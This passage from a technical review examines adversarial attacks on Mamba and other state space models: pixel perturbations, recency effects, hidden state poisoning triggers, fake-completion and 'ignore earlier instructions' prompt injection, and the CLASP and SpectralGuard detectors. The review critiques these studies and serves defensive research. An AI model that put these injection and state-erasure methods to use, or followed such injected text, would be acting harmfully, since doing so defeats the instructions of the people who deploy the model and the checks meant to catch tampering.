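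TRADES avoided this collapse for most of the models, but its MNIST results weaken the case for attention. All five models scored at least 98% under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, S4 and DSS scored 89%, S5 81%, Mamba 53% and Mega 11%. Mega, which uses attention, was the most robust TRADES-trained network on CIFAR-10 but the least robust on MNIST.

Qi and colleagues also ran the comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, where each picture becomes 4,096 tokens. After PGD training, Mega again had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 5.9%, compared with 4.1% for Mamba and 3.4% for S4. These scores are weak evidence about architecture because they are close to chance, which would be 2% for the networks' 50 possible outputs if the classes were equally common.

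### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting occurs when a network keeps improving on attacked training images but stops improving, or gets worse, on attacked images it hasn't seen. During PGD training, Mega's accuracy on test images under PGD-10 peaked at 40.5% in the 39th of 180 rounds and then fell to 30.7%. By the end, its accuracy under attack was over 40 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

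The figures in the table above come from each network's best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. Choosing it on the test images inflates the results for every model, and most of all for Mega. At the end of PGD training, Mega had the lowest PGD-10 accuracy of the five, slightly below S5's 31.1% and well below S4's 35.7%.

Mega's accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 25.8% to 25.3%, so most of the robustness it lost after round 39 was resistance to PGD-10 that had never protected it against the stronger attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, Mega's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 5.9% to 1.1%. Mamba's also fell, from 4.1% to 1.9%, so attention isn't necessary for robust overfitting.

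To find the source of Mega's overfitting, Qi and colleagues measured the distance between the internal vectors for a clean and an attacked image before and after each component. Mega's attention layer reduced this distance by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images. No other component had a comparable gap between training and test images. This supports their view that attention caused the overfitting, although they didn't train a Mega without attention to check.

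### The adaptive scaling module

If attention helps by rescaling the recurrence's output, as Qi and colleagues propose, a cheaper operation might do the same without the overfitting. Their adaptive scaling module replaces the output y_t of an S4 or DSS layer with

σ(L_1(y_t)) ⊙ y_t + σ(L_2(y_t))

where L_1 and L_2 are learned linear maps and σ is here a ReLU, a sigmoid or a tanh. With a sigmoid, the first term resembles an LSTM's output gate, except that the gate depends on the layer's own output.

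On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues tested the three functions on two architectures with four training methods. The module raised accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 of the 24 combinations. DSS with ReLU and TRADES had the best result, rising from 32.6% to 37.6%, about the same as Mega's 37.5%. S4 with ReLU and TRADES rose from 30.6% to 35.9%. With either PGD training or TRADES, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one percentage point between the best checkpoint and the last.

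The exception was DSS with ReLU and PGD training, whose accuracy rose from 37.3% to 40.7% under PGD-10 but fell from 31.7% to 28.5% under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained Mega also scores high under the training attack and low under AutoAttack. The module can apparently help a network adapt to one attack as well as become more robust, and accuracy under PGD-10 doesn't distinguish the two.

The module also lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of DSS on MNIST after TRADES training, by 0.5 points with ReLU and 0.2 points with a sigmoid. On Tiny-ImageNet, all the gains were below one point.

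Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, by 4.7 points for S4 with ReLU and TRADES, so part of the improvement under attack may come from a better classifier. The module also triples the weights in the linear layers of an S4 block if L_1 and L_2 each map 128 numbers to 128. Qi and colleagues don't report a control with the same number of extra weights but no multiplication, or results for the module under ordinary training, either of which would show whether the rescaling matters.

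### The error theorem

They also offer a mathematical reason why state space layers gain little from adversarial training. Suppose the attacker adds a change to each input, with average μ and average square at most M. Their theorem bounds the expected squared error E, summed over all L outputs. For a layer with a fixed update rule, it reads

μ² c_1 (CB)² Σ |λ_min|^(j−1) ≤ E ≤ c_2 M (CB)² Σ |λ_max|^(j−1)

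where j runs from 1 to L, and λ_min and λ_max are the eigenvalues of A with the smallest and largest absolute values. Qi and colleagues argue that the left side is a fixed minimum that increases with the length of the sequence, so S4 can't avoid accumulating error however long it trains.

If the attack brightens pixels as often as it darkens them, μ is zero and so is the minimum. The error can still be above zero, but the theorem no longer shows that it must be large. If μ is nonzero, the minimum levels off as the sequence grows, because the powers of λ_min add up to at most 1/(1 − |λ_min|), which is 10 for an eigenvalue of 0.9. The minimum also depends on the weights, so adversarial training can lower it by changing A, B and C.

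The upper limit has a more basic fault, which is that it is false for some layers. The theory section described a layer that subtracts the output of a channel with a = 0.98 from that of a channel with a = 0.99. Its CB is 1 − 1 = 0, so the theorem implies that no attack can change its output, but its gain over 200 words is about 37. The error is in a step of the proof that compares CA^jB with CB as if the state were a single number. Even where the upper limit holds, it is very loose, because c_2, which is supposed to be constant, grows with the square of the length. By the definition in the proof, c_2 is about 425,000 for 1,024 pixels.

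For Mamba, Qi and colleagues claim that the error can explode as the step size Δ approaches zero. They start from the formula that converts B into its step-by-step form. With a single state coordinate, it is

(e^(ΔA) − 1) · (ΔA)^(-1) · ΔB

As Δ shrinks, the middle factor grows without limit and the first factor shrinks at the same rate, so their product approaches 1. The remaining factor, ΔB, goes to zero. With A = −1 and B = 1, the result is 0.00995 for Δ = 0.01 and about 0.0001 for Δ = 0.0001. A token with a tiny step size therefore adds almost nothing to the state, which is how Mamba ignores tokens.

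The proof also uses the same weights for the original and altered inputs, which is correct for S4 but not for Mamba, where altering a token changes the decay factor. The proof omits the resulting term, (a′_k − a_k) h_(k-1), as does the Lyapunov argument of Halloran and colleagues.

Qi and colleagues report a measurement that seems to confirm an explosion, but it depends on the scale of the vectors. In the TRADES-trained Mamba, the measured difference between the vectors for clean and attacked images grew more than 40-fold across the state space layer, far more than in the other models. Qi and colleagues divided the mean squared difference by the size of the clean vectors rather than by the square of that size. A layer that multiplied every vector by 40 would therefore raise the measure 40-fold without increasing the relative difference between the clean and attacked images. The normalisation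 step at the end of each block would then remove this scale factor. The second measure, which compares the two sequences after a softmax, also depends on scale.

The changed decay factors could also account for some of the growth, and the published measurements can't separate the two explanations. Whatever its cause, the growth had little effect on the answers. After training with TRADES, Mamba's accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.9% and S4's was 30.6%.

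### Comparisons with other architectures

The five models include no CNN, plain transformer or LSTM, so these results don't show how state space models compare with any of them. Studies of Mamba variants built for vision, such as *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) and *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025), include other architectures but concern two-dimensional images. The second also reports robustness to unusual kinds of images, not to attacks.

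A comparison of ordinary image classifiers suggests that the training recipe can strongly affect robustness. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that Bai and co-authors compared a vision transformer and a CNN of matched size in 2021. Earlier studies had found transformers more robust to attack, but that advantage disappeared when the CNN was trained in the same way, with the transformer's optimiser and data augmentation. The transformer was still better on unusual kinds of picture.

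### Early and late pixels

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, included a transformer and asked where in the sequence each model is most exposed. They begin with a theorem about a single layer with a diagonal update rule, which covers both S4 and Mamba. If every decay factor lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the inputs are bounded, then

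|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ K · A_max^(t−s)

where A_max is the largest decay factor and K doesn't depend on the positions s and t.

The proof splits the influence of token s into two parts: what the token adds to the state, and how it changes the decay of everything before it. The theorem of Qi and colleagues omits the second part. Both parts are then multiplied by the decay factors of all later tokens, each at most A_max.

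How fast the limit falls depends only on A_max. From the last pixel of a CIFAR-10 image back to the first, it shrinks to about 0.003% of its size when A_max is 0.99, but only to 36% when A_max is 0.999. K also becomes large when A_max is close to 1. Because this is an upper limit, it can't prove that recent tokens have a strong influence. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured influence in trained Mamba language models, where it fell roughly exponentially with distance. They attribute part of this decline to Mamba's starting values for A, which make the state decay quickly.

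For the image test, they trained small three-layer networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then replaced stretches of pixels in the test images with random noise. They tested Mamba, a transformer, H3, which combines state space layers with multiplicative gates, and RWKV, a recurrent network derived from attention. The table gives accuracy in percent. Each row of an image is 32 tokens, so the last 32 tokens are the bottom row.

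| Pixels replaced | H3 | RWKV | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.4 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| First 10 | 65.4 | 47.0 | 66.4 | 50.0 |
| Last 10 | 62.9 | 19.4 | 34.8 | 57.1 |
| First 32 | 65.4 | 46.6 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| Middle 32 | 60.3 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Last 32 | 56.9 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 53.5 |
| First 256 | 63.9 | 44.8 | 59.7 | 26.3 |
| Last 256 | 39.4 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 24.9 |

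Mamba lost 81.24% of its accuracy when noise was added to the bottom row, which left it close to the 10% expected from guessing. It lost 2.30% when the noise was in the top row. The noise is random, although Wang and colleagues call this an adversarial attack. An attacker who chose the pixel values could presumably reduce accuracy more while changing fewer pixels.

They present the transformer as the more robust model. It was more robust than Mamba to noise at the end of the sequence, but noise in the top row, at the beginning, cut its accuracy by 13 points. Mamba stayed more accurate than the transformer in all the regions they tested except those at the very end. H3 stayed more accurate than the transformer in every region, although noise in the bottom row removed a larger share of H3's accuracy than of the transformer's.

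H3 is hard to explain with the theorem alone. The theorem applies to its state space layers as well as to Mamba's, yet noise in the bottom row cost H3 only 13% of its accuracy. One relevant difference is that H3 has the same update rule for every token, while the decay in Mamba and RWKV depends on the token. In the version of RWKV they tested, the decay factor has the form

a_t = e^(−w) / (e^(−w) + e^(k_t))

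where w is a learned constant and the network computes k_t from the current token. With w = 0, a token with k_t = 5 leaves less than 1% of the old state. So noise at the end of a picture may do its damage by erasing what Mamba and RWKV have already read, beyond the misleading content that it adds. Le Mercier and colleagues rely on erasure of this kind in their attacks on language models. Three models are too few to confirm the explanation, and H3 may just have learned slower decay. Recording the step sizes that Mamba assigns to noise pixels would test it.

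A second experiment used pixels from real photographs instead of noise. Wang and colleagues chose a target class, such as "horse", and replaced the first or last part of each picture with the corresponding part of a horse picture. The state space models classified the altered pictures as "horse" far more often when the last part was replaced than when the first part was. For the transformer, it made little difference which part was replaced.

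These replacements covered 25% or 47% of the picture, because smaller ones rarely produced the target answer, whereas ten pixels of noise were enough to halve Mamba's accuracy. The two results aren't directly comparable, because forcing one particular answer is harder than causing any error, but they fit the idea that unnatural pixel values do more harm than a late position in the sequence does by itself. A person might also be unsure of the label when part of a horse replaces nearly half of the picture.

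### How the classifier reads the sequence

Mamba's weakness at the end of the image depends partly on how Wang and colleagues set up the classification. They deliberately added a special token after the last pixel and classified the image from the output at that token alone. They note that averaging the outputs over all positions, or putting the special token in the middle, is generally more robust, but didn't suit a study of recency.

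Averaging gives every output the same weight, including those the network computed before it reached the corrupted row. In the scalar example of the theory section, the first word had more influence on the average than the last word. Qi and colleagues averaged the outputs, so their results may have depended little on the weakness that Wang and colleagues found.

For text, the result therefore applies most directly to language models, which predict the next token from the output at the latest position. It applies less to a classifier that averages over all words. A bidirectional classifier differs from both because its second network reads the end of the text first.

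### The claim about system prompts and the proposed fix

Wang and colleagues extend their findings to language models, where the system prompt (the developer's instructions) usually comes before the user's text. They argue that a state space model gives more weight to recent tokens, so an attacker can bypass the system prompt by adding instructions at the end. They write that their targeted attack experiments "reveal" this vulnerability, but those experiments used only images. The paper includes no experiment in which a language model is given a system prompt or a jailbreak is attempted. The closest one tests whether models can retrieve a fact from a long document, which concerns forgetting and involves no attacker.

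They also suggest that fine-tuning may not remove the vulnerability, because recency bias is present whatever the weights are. The theorem doesn't support that, since training can move A_max close enough to 1 that the limit has little effect over a prompt of ordinary length. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to give system prompt tokens large step sizes and later tokens small ones, which would keep more of the system prompt in the state.

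Their proposed fix, polarisation, sets the decay factor of one state coordinate to 1, so its contents never decay, and that of another to 0, so it holds only the current token. The remaining decay factors are trained. The coordinate set to 0 counteracts another problem they identify, that the vectors of different tokens become more and more alike over many layers. In the Mamba model they examined, the largest and smallest decay factors differed by less than 0.5 in over 60% of channels, so few channels had both a slowly decaying and a quickly decaying coordinate.

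Polarisation raised the accuracy of a four-layer Mamba from 33.5% to 81.6% on a recall task in which the network reads 256 pairs of keys and values and then has to give the value for each key. The pixel tests weren't repeated with the polarised model, so the effect of polarisation on robustness is unknown.

A coordinate with a decay factor of exactly 1 can't lose its contents to a later token, which should help against erasure. But it also keeps, at full strength, everything an attacker adds at any position. Polarisation might therefore protect a system prompt from being overwritten but make the model more sensitive to many small changes spread over the text.

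### From pixels to words

The decay theorem also applies to word substitution. Its bound on the derivative holds for every input in a bounded region, and the vectors of a finite vocabulary all fit inside such a region, so swapping one word vector for another changes a later output by at most the distance between the two vectors times K · A_max^(t−s). The theorem does not cover insertions. Its bound also applies to only one layer at a time, and in a stack of layers an earlier word can affect the output more than the last one, as the theory section showed.

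The lesson about weak attacks also applies to text, since Huang and colleagues found the same problem with typos in film reviews. If a state space text classifier scored well under the attack used in training, that would be equally poor evidence of robustness.

There is less reason to expect Qi and colleagues' rankings to hold for text. Their attacker makes 1,024 tiny changes, which a layer with long memory can add up. A synonym attack makes perhaps ten large changes, so the length of the memory matters much less. Adaptive scaling would be easy to try on text because it needs only two extra linear maps per layer. Bouri and Saoud's S4 classifier would be a natural first model to test it on.

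The position tests are harder to adapt to text because words differ in importance far more than rows of pixels do. A language model can safely forget an article but not a negation. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that work such as Wang and colleagues' explains when Mamba forgets, but not what it forgets in natural inputs. A test on reviews could replace the same number of equally important words near the beginning and near the end, and compare a classifier that uses only the last output with one that averages all outputs.

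## Attacks on Mamba-based and hybrid language models

Hidden state poisoning, an attack by Le Mercier and colleagues, exploits Mamba's token-dependent step size. The attacker inserts text, which they call a trigger, to make the model lose earlier information, such as the facts in a document. The trigger needn't contain a task for the model to perform.

### How a few tokens can erase a state

In a state coordinate with A = −1, a token with step size Δ multiplies the old state by exp(−Δ). Six tokens with Δ = 2 multiply it by exp(−12), or about 6 × 10^-6, and no later token can restore what the coordinate held. Six tokens with Δ = 0.01 would leave 94% of the old state.

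Le Mercier and colleagues also work out how long a trigger has to be. Suppose each of its tokens multiplies the old state h by at most ρ, and the last token adds new content of size m. After L tokens the new content outweighs what remains of the old state if

L > log(‖h‖/m) / log(1/ρ)

For a state 100 times as large as the new content, this takes 7 tokens at ρ = 0.5 but 459 at ρ = 0.99. Every token Mamba processes shrinks the old state at least slightly, so the formula also applies to ordinary text if it is long enough. A short trigger works only if the vocabulary has tokens that make most of the state decay quickly at the same time, and we can't tell from the formula whether it does.

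S4 isn't vulnerable to this attack within a layer, because its decay is fixed, so an attacker can't speed up the forgetting. LSTMs should be closer to Mamba, since six words that held a forget gate at 0.1 would leave only a millionth of the cell's old value. However, an attacker has less direct control over an LSTM's gates. This comparison is inferred from the formulas, not from test results.

An attention layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so a trigger can draw attention away from them but can't delete them. Lyapunov stability and contraction constraints don't protect Mamba from such deletion, because neither sets a minimum on how much of its earlier contents the state keeps.

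To check the mechanism in Mamba-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token triggers. They compared the hidden state after a text plus a trigger with the state after the trigger alone. The cosine similarity reached 0.997, where 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. Even at that similarity, the difference between the states can be about 8% as long as the state itself, and it could carry information. Most triggers optimised on the first layer's output harmed the model's answers less than handwritten triggers did, so overwriting the first layer is evidently not enough to make a 64-layer model forget.

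### Mamba and Pythia on RoBench-25

RoBench-25 tests whether a model remembers a text that it read before the trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues took 120 abstracts from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, recent enough that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and prepared two true-or-false questions on each. The model reads one abstract, a trigger, up to six unrelated abstracts, and then the questions about the first abstract. Guessing gets half of them right, so the score corrects for chance:

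score = max(0, 2 × accuracy − 1)

The seven main triggers are short texts in ordinary language, which Le Mercier and colleagues wrote without using the models' weights.

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither model was further trained to follow instructions. Without a trigger, Mamba scored 0.242, with 149 of 240 answers correct. The triggers lowered that score by 62% on average, and five of the seven reductions were statistically significant. The most harmful trigger lowered it to 0.017, with 122 answers correct.

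Without a trigger, Pythia scored only 0.033, or 124 correct answers out of 240, which is barely better than guessing. Its average score over the seven triggers works out at 0.053, a rise of 59% (the paper gives 41%) but only about two more correct answers. Pythia's score without a trigger was so close to chance that the attack could hardly lower it, so these results aren't evidence that transformers resist the attack. Even under the triggers, Mamba's average score of about 0.09 was higher than Pythia's.

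Three transformers that can answer the questions provide better evidence. No trigger affected SmolLM3-3B, which is about the same size as Mamba-2.8b, or the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But these models differ from Mamba in training data as well as architecture, and their instruction training may have taught them to ignore such text. Questions easy enough for Pythia would make the matched pair much more informative.

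The first version of the paper reported a larger effect on Mamba because of a fault in the scoring code. Under the paper's trigger G, the code cut the first letter off every answer, so "rue" and "alse" counted as errors and Mamba appeared to score zero. With the fault corrected, Mamba's accuracy, averaged over four versions of the prompt, was 59.7% under trigger G and 61.5% without a trigger.

The four versions came from two optional defences: a warning at the start to disregard any instruction to forget, and a reminder before the questions to concentrate on the first abstract. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the warning makes the models perform worse. Without a trigger, the warning did lower Mamba's score, from 0.242 to 0.192. But under the six triggers other than G, the average score was 0.08 with neither defence, 0.12 with the warning alone and 0.15 with the reminder alone.

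### Erased memory or a misleading format

Some of the most effective triggers are fake completions, which imitate an answer the model has already given. They could work by erasing the model's state, or by making the earlier text look like part of a finished exchange. A search through many trigger variants on Mamba supports the second explanation. The strongest trigger it found, a fake completion stating that the earlier text was gone, reduced accuracy by 7.5 points, from 59.2% to 51.7%. A matched version stating that the text had been kept still reduced accuracy by 5.4 points. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore attribute most of the effect to the format rather than the instruction to forget.

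A misleading format could also confuse a transformer. Researchers could test whether the state decays by recording the step sizes that Mamba assigns to the trigger, its harmless twin, and a neutral sentence of the same length. If the trigger and twin caused no more decay than the neutral sentence, erasure couldn't explain the lost answers.

The search also suggests that small differences may be unreliable. With the reminder, the same model scored 59.2% with an empty trigger in the search's baseline and 63.8% with no trigger in the main test. That gap of 11 questions is nearly as large as the effect of the harmless twin. The scoring fault had affected another 38 of the 146 triggers in the search, because searching for low scores also finds scoring mistakes.

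Attacking Mamba-2 is slightly different because its state is divided into heads, and every coordinate in a head has the same decay factor. One token can therefore clear a whole head, but an attacker has to clear many heads at once.

With the reminder and no trigger, Mamba-2-2.7b answered 134 questions correctly, a score of 0.117. Three of the seven main triggers lowered its score to between 0.058 and 0.075, while three others raised it, one of them to 0.267. In a further search, 37 of 95 triggers brought the score to zero, and all 37 were fake completions. The model only had to lose 14 correct answers to reach zero, though Le Mercier and colleagues describe this as a collapse. The lowest accuracy they report for these triggers is 45.8%. The search also chose new triggers by their scores on the test questions, which exaggerates the best results. A harmless fake completion reduced the score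 to 0.075, so format seems to matter in Mamba-2 as well.

### Activity in the middle layers

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each Mamba layer outputs for the token just after the trigger. In layers 28 to 37, longer vectors correlated with lower scores, with coefficients between −0.91 and −0.97. They suggest that poisoning has two stages, in which the first layer's state is overwritten and the middle layers then amplify the damage. This is plausible because earlier work found that Mamba processes facts in its middle layers.

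The strongest correlation, −0.97 in layer 29, is based on eight points (seven triggers and the prompt without one). The published scores with the reminder reproduce it only if trigger G's score is left at the zero caused by the scoring fault. Changing that score to 0.19, trigger G's average after the correction, weakens the correlation to about −0.5. Without the reminder, the corrected scores give a correlation of only about −0.15.

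Leaving out trigger G gives −0.94 for the prompts with the reminder, so there may be a real relationship among the other triggers. But trigger G produced the longest vectors in layer 29 while doing almost no harm, so vector length isn't a reliable measure of how much the model has forgotten. The ten layers are also the most strongly correlated of the 64, and some layers will correlate well with eight scores by chance.

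### Jamba and Nemotron

In a hybrid model, attention layers may recover what the Mamba layers have lost. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, was practically unaffected by all seven triggers, scoring at least 0.992 under each.

One optimised trigger, which contained a special end-of-document token, did reduce Jamba's score to zero. The same trigger also reduced Pythia's score to zero, although Pythia has no recurrent state to poison. Le Mercier and colleagues accept that this trigger doesn't work through the hidden state alone.

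The scoring fault may also explain the collapse. In the later search on Mamba, they attribute a score of zero for the special token by itself to this fault. The old code left special tokens out when it converted the model's output to text, but counted them in the length of the prompt that it cut away, so it could have removed the answer from any model for which the marker is a special token. The Llama models use a different end marker, which would explain why their scores stayed high. Reading the generated tokens directly for Jamba and Pythia would show whether the collapse is real.

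Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA hybrid with 30 billion parameters, has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, a higher ratio of attention to Mamba layers than Jamba's. It scored 0.892 without a trigger and between 0.900 and 1.000 under six of the seven triggers. The special token didn't lower its score (0.958), but trigger G reduced it to 0.683, or 25 fewer correct answers. Mamba was almost immune to that trigger after the scoring correction, so the weakness probably doesn't come from the recurrence alone. Trigger G is an instruction to disregard the preceding text, and Nemotron may have followed it because it was trained to follow instructions.

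### Prompt injection after a trigger

An attacker may want to make the model perform a task as well as forget one. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore ran an existing prompt injection benchmark on Jamba and two Llama models, with three types of task: sentiment analysis, spam detection and recognising duplicate sentences. The table shows average attack success on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures in brackets are the ratio of this score to the success of the injected task with nothing in front of it.

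| Text before the injected task | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 (1.15) | 0.467 (1.16) | 0.388 (1.43) |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 (1.25) | 0.498 (1.24) | 0.142 (0.52) |
| Fake completion | 0.713 (1.46) | 0.380 (0.94) | 0.398 (1.46) |
| All three combined | 0.743 (1.52) | 0.510 (1.27) | 0.165 (0.61) |

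The combined attack raised success against Jamba 1.52-fold, more than against either Llama model. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden state poisoning strengthens prompt injection in hybrids. The separate attacks make that interpretation doubtful, because they produced similar increases in transformers, which have no recurrent state. Escape characters and the order to ignore instructions each raised success by almost the same ratio in Jamba as in the smaller Llama, and the fake completion raised it by the same ratio in Jamba as in the larger Llama.

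Attacks succeeded most often against Jamba, and a fake completion raised the success rate against it by 0.22, compared with 0.13 against the larger Llama. But Jamba was also the most vulnerable model without a trigger, so its training may be the cause. In some rows, the two Llama models differ from each other as much as from Jamba, even though they share an architecture. Comparing Jamba with an attention-only model trained on the same data would help show whether Jamba's architecture is responsible, as would measuring how much of the earlier text Jamba's recurrent layers still hold after each trigger.

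### CLASP, a detector for triggers

Even if triggers work partly through their format, a system can try to detect them before the main model reads the document. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) trained such a detector in *CLASP*. It runs the document through a separate Mamba model and describes each token by 409 numbers, taken from the outputs of 26 of its layers. These numbers include the length and spread of the output vectors, and the activity of 13 coordinates that respond unusually strongly to triggers. A set of decision trees then labels each token as harmless or malicious. Keeping only the 200 most useful numbers reduces accuracy only slightly.

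They built the data from 2,483 résumés, because an applicant might try to manipulate a model that screens job applications. Each résumé appears in three versions: unaltered, with one or two triggers, and with harmless sentences in place of the triggers. There are 15 triggers and 15 harmless sentences, and the three versions together contain about 9.5 million tokens.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items that the detector flags). A document counts as flagged if the detector flags at least one of its tokens.

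| Triggers in the test | F1 for documents |
|---|---|
| All seen in training, in other résumés | 0.993 |
| One left out of training at a time | 0.969 |
| Unfamiliar group 1 | 0.943 |
| Unfamiliar group 2 | 0.983 |
| Unfamiliar group 3 | 0.822 |

The last three rows come from dividing the triggers into three groups of similar texts, training on two groups and testing on the third. These tests are the closest to what an attacker with a new kind of trigger would face. For individual tokens, the average F1 over the three groups was 0.792, so CLASP is less reliable at marking which tokens are malicious.

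The third group's F1 of 0.822 seems to overstate how well CLASP would work in practice. A third of the test documents contained triggers, and the reported precision and recall imply that CLASP caught 83% of those and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If only one résumé in 100 contained such a trigger, about eleven of every twelve flagged résumés would contain no trigger. With familiar triggers, the false alarm rate was about 0.4%, so at the same one-in-100 rate, roughly seven in ten flagged résumés would contain a trigger.

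These figures also use the alarm threshold that gives the best F1 in each test. That threshold ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 across the three groups, and someone deploying CLASP couldn't know the right one for unseen triggers.

CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens per second, so an average résumé takes a little over a second. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review what it flags, partly because semicolons and the pronoun "I" often cause false alarms. They tested it only on résumés and not against attackers who design triggers to avoid detection.

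It is also uncertain whether CLASP detects memory loss or only a style of writing. The label "malicious" means a token belongs to an inserted trigger, whether or not the model forgot anything. Le Mercier and colleagues checked on RoBench-25 that their triggers were harmful, but they may have done so before correcting the scoring fault. One of the triggers closely resembles trigger G. Rescoring all 15 triggers would show how many make Mamba forget.

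### SpectralGuard and its theorems

Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, proposes to monitor the decay itself. The signal is the spectral radius ρ of Mamba's update matrix, which is diagonal, so ρ is simply the largest decay factor:

ρ_t = max over i of exp(Δ_t a_i)

where the a_i are the diagonal entries of A. If even the largest factor is small, every coordinate is losing its contents. SpectralGuard tracks ρ in all layers as the model reads and raises an alarm when it falls too low.

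To test SpectralGuard, Bonetto used an attack that lowers ρ using the model's gradients. It reduced ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy by 42 to 53 points on recall, questions about long texts, mathematics and programming. SpectralGuard detected this attack with an F1 of 0.961, and the strongest adaptive attack with an F1 of 0.842. The tests covered Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Bonetto also reports that the method transfers to Zamba2, a hybrid. The high score against the non-adaptive attack is unsurprising, since that attack lowers the quantity that SpectralGuard monitors. Fake completions that mislead through their format could leave ρ unchanged.

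Bonetto's first theorem limits how many steps H a memory can last:

H ≤ log K / log(1/ρ)

K measures the initial state relative to both the new input that can accumulate and the weakest signal that still counts as remembered. For K = 100, the memory limit is 228 tokens at ρ = 0.98 and 4 tokens at ρ = 0.32. This supports the idea that a persistently low ρ means a short memory, but not the abstract's description of memory falling from millions of tokens to dozens. With K fixed, this drop in ρ shortens the limit only 56-fold.

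The theorem also does not cover cases where ρ stays high. Suppose a trigger clears every channel of a layer except one, which keeps a decay factor of 0.99. The largest factor is still 0.99, so ρ stays high even though nearly the whole state is gone. An average over channels, or a count of the channels that have lost most of their contents, would detect this. A low ρ may also be normal in harmless text, because Mamba's selectivity exists partly to let the model drop irrelevant material.

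Another of Bonetto's theorems is meant to show why a defender must examine the model's internals. It states that for any detector that uses only the outputs, some input lowers ρ below the critical value and still passes with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This is false as stated, because a detector could reject every input. Even for useful detectors, the proof sketch assumes that the attacker can find tokens that lower ρ while keeping the outputs close to normal. The sketch relies on the decay being continuous in Δ, but an attacker has to choose from a finite vocabulary, and the same tokens affect both the decay and the output.

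Bonetto claims in the introduction to prove that no output-only defence can detect this kind of attack, but later describes the theorem as an existence result, not a general impossibility. The experiments are better evidence for SpectralGuard than the theorems.

### Writing text and altering the state

The attacks so far need only text, even when the attacker uses the model's weights to find it. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) considers a wider range of attackers and lists five places where they might intervene: the input, the state update, the selection mechanism, the output layer and the stored states. Someone who writes a document controls the input directly and can influence selection and the state through it. Changing the stored states directly requires access to the running system.

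In Parmar's test of that stronger attacker, gradient-optimised changes to the hidden state moved the output 156 times as far as random changes did. Optimised changes outdo random ones in almost any network, so this ratio doesn't show that state space models are unusually fragile. The effect disappeared when Parmar trained the model with a penalty that couples the state more tightly to the rest of the computation. An attacker who can overwrite a running model's memory could also change its output directly, or alter a transformer's stored keys and values.

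An experiment on DNA sequences is closer to a text attack because it changes the input. It measures the share of steps at which the hidden state differs from the original by more than a set amount. With a budget of 50, targeted changes raised this share to 0.519, compared with 0.086 for random changes. However, the hidden state should change when the input does, and the share doesn't measure how many predictions became wrong.

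Three of Parmar's proposed attacks would matter more for text if they worked. The first is a backdoor whose trigger takes effect thousands of steps later. The second fills the state with varied material until the model loses important information. The third manipulates Mamba's step sizes, as hidden state poisoning is meant to do. Parmar lists the experiments on all three as pending and gives only theoretical predictions.

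The stored states could be a practical risk if a service reused them across users, because one user's text could then influence another's answers without anyone having access to the system's memory. Transformer services also store representations of earlier text, as keys and values, so services need to keep users' data separate with either architecture.

### Distilled hybrids and prompt injection

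Promptfoo's *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws*, an entry in an online catalogue of vulnerabilities, makes a firmer claim about Mamba and prompt injection. It states that Mamba-2 models and hybrids distilled from transformers (trained to imitate them) are less robust than pure transformers to attacks that hide instructions inside other text or use control codes that terminals interpret as formatting. The entry advises using pure transformers where the threat of such attacks is high, but it documents no independent reproduction of the result.

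Its source is *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (2025), in which Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues compared models with similar training data and, separately, models with similar mathematical ability. The claims in the abstract are more qualified than the catalogue entry. They report that accounting for the variability of outputs can make findings less definitive, and that for some attacks both transformers and Mamba variants showed notably increased vulnerability.

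Much of the study concerns how to avoid false certainty. Attack collections often contain many nearly identical prompts, so one weakness can be counted many times. Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts with similar meanings and assume that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success. They also repeat each prompt, because a language model's answer can vary. If attacks from one group succeed in 3 of 10 attempts, and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 61%. With ten attempts on each of two architectures, only a large difference between them would be detectable.

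A 2026 workshop version of the study compares Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, the pair that Le Mercier and colleagues used, under four sets of attacks. Llewellyn and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for Mamba. The comparison is a useful independent check on the architecture, but it measures whether attacks produce unwanted outputs rather than whether the model remembers a text.

Distilled models are harder to interpret because distillation changes the training as well as the layers. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) describes hybrids that reuse weights from a Llama model's attention layers and are then trained on mathematics problems. One has 6 attention layers out of 26. Such training could weaken resistance to injected instructions even if the student were also a transformer.

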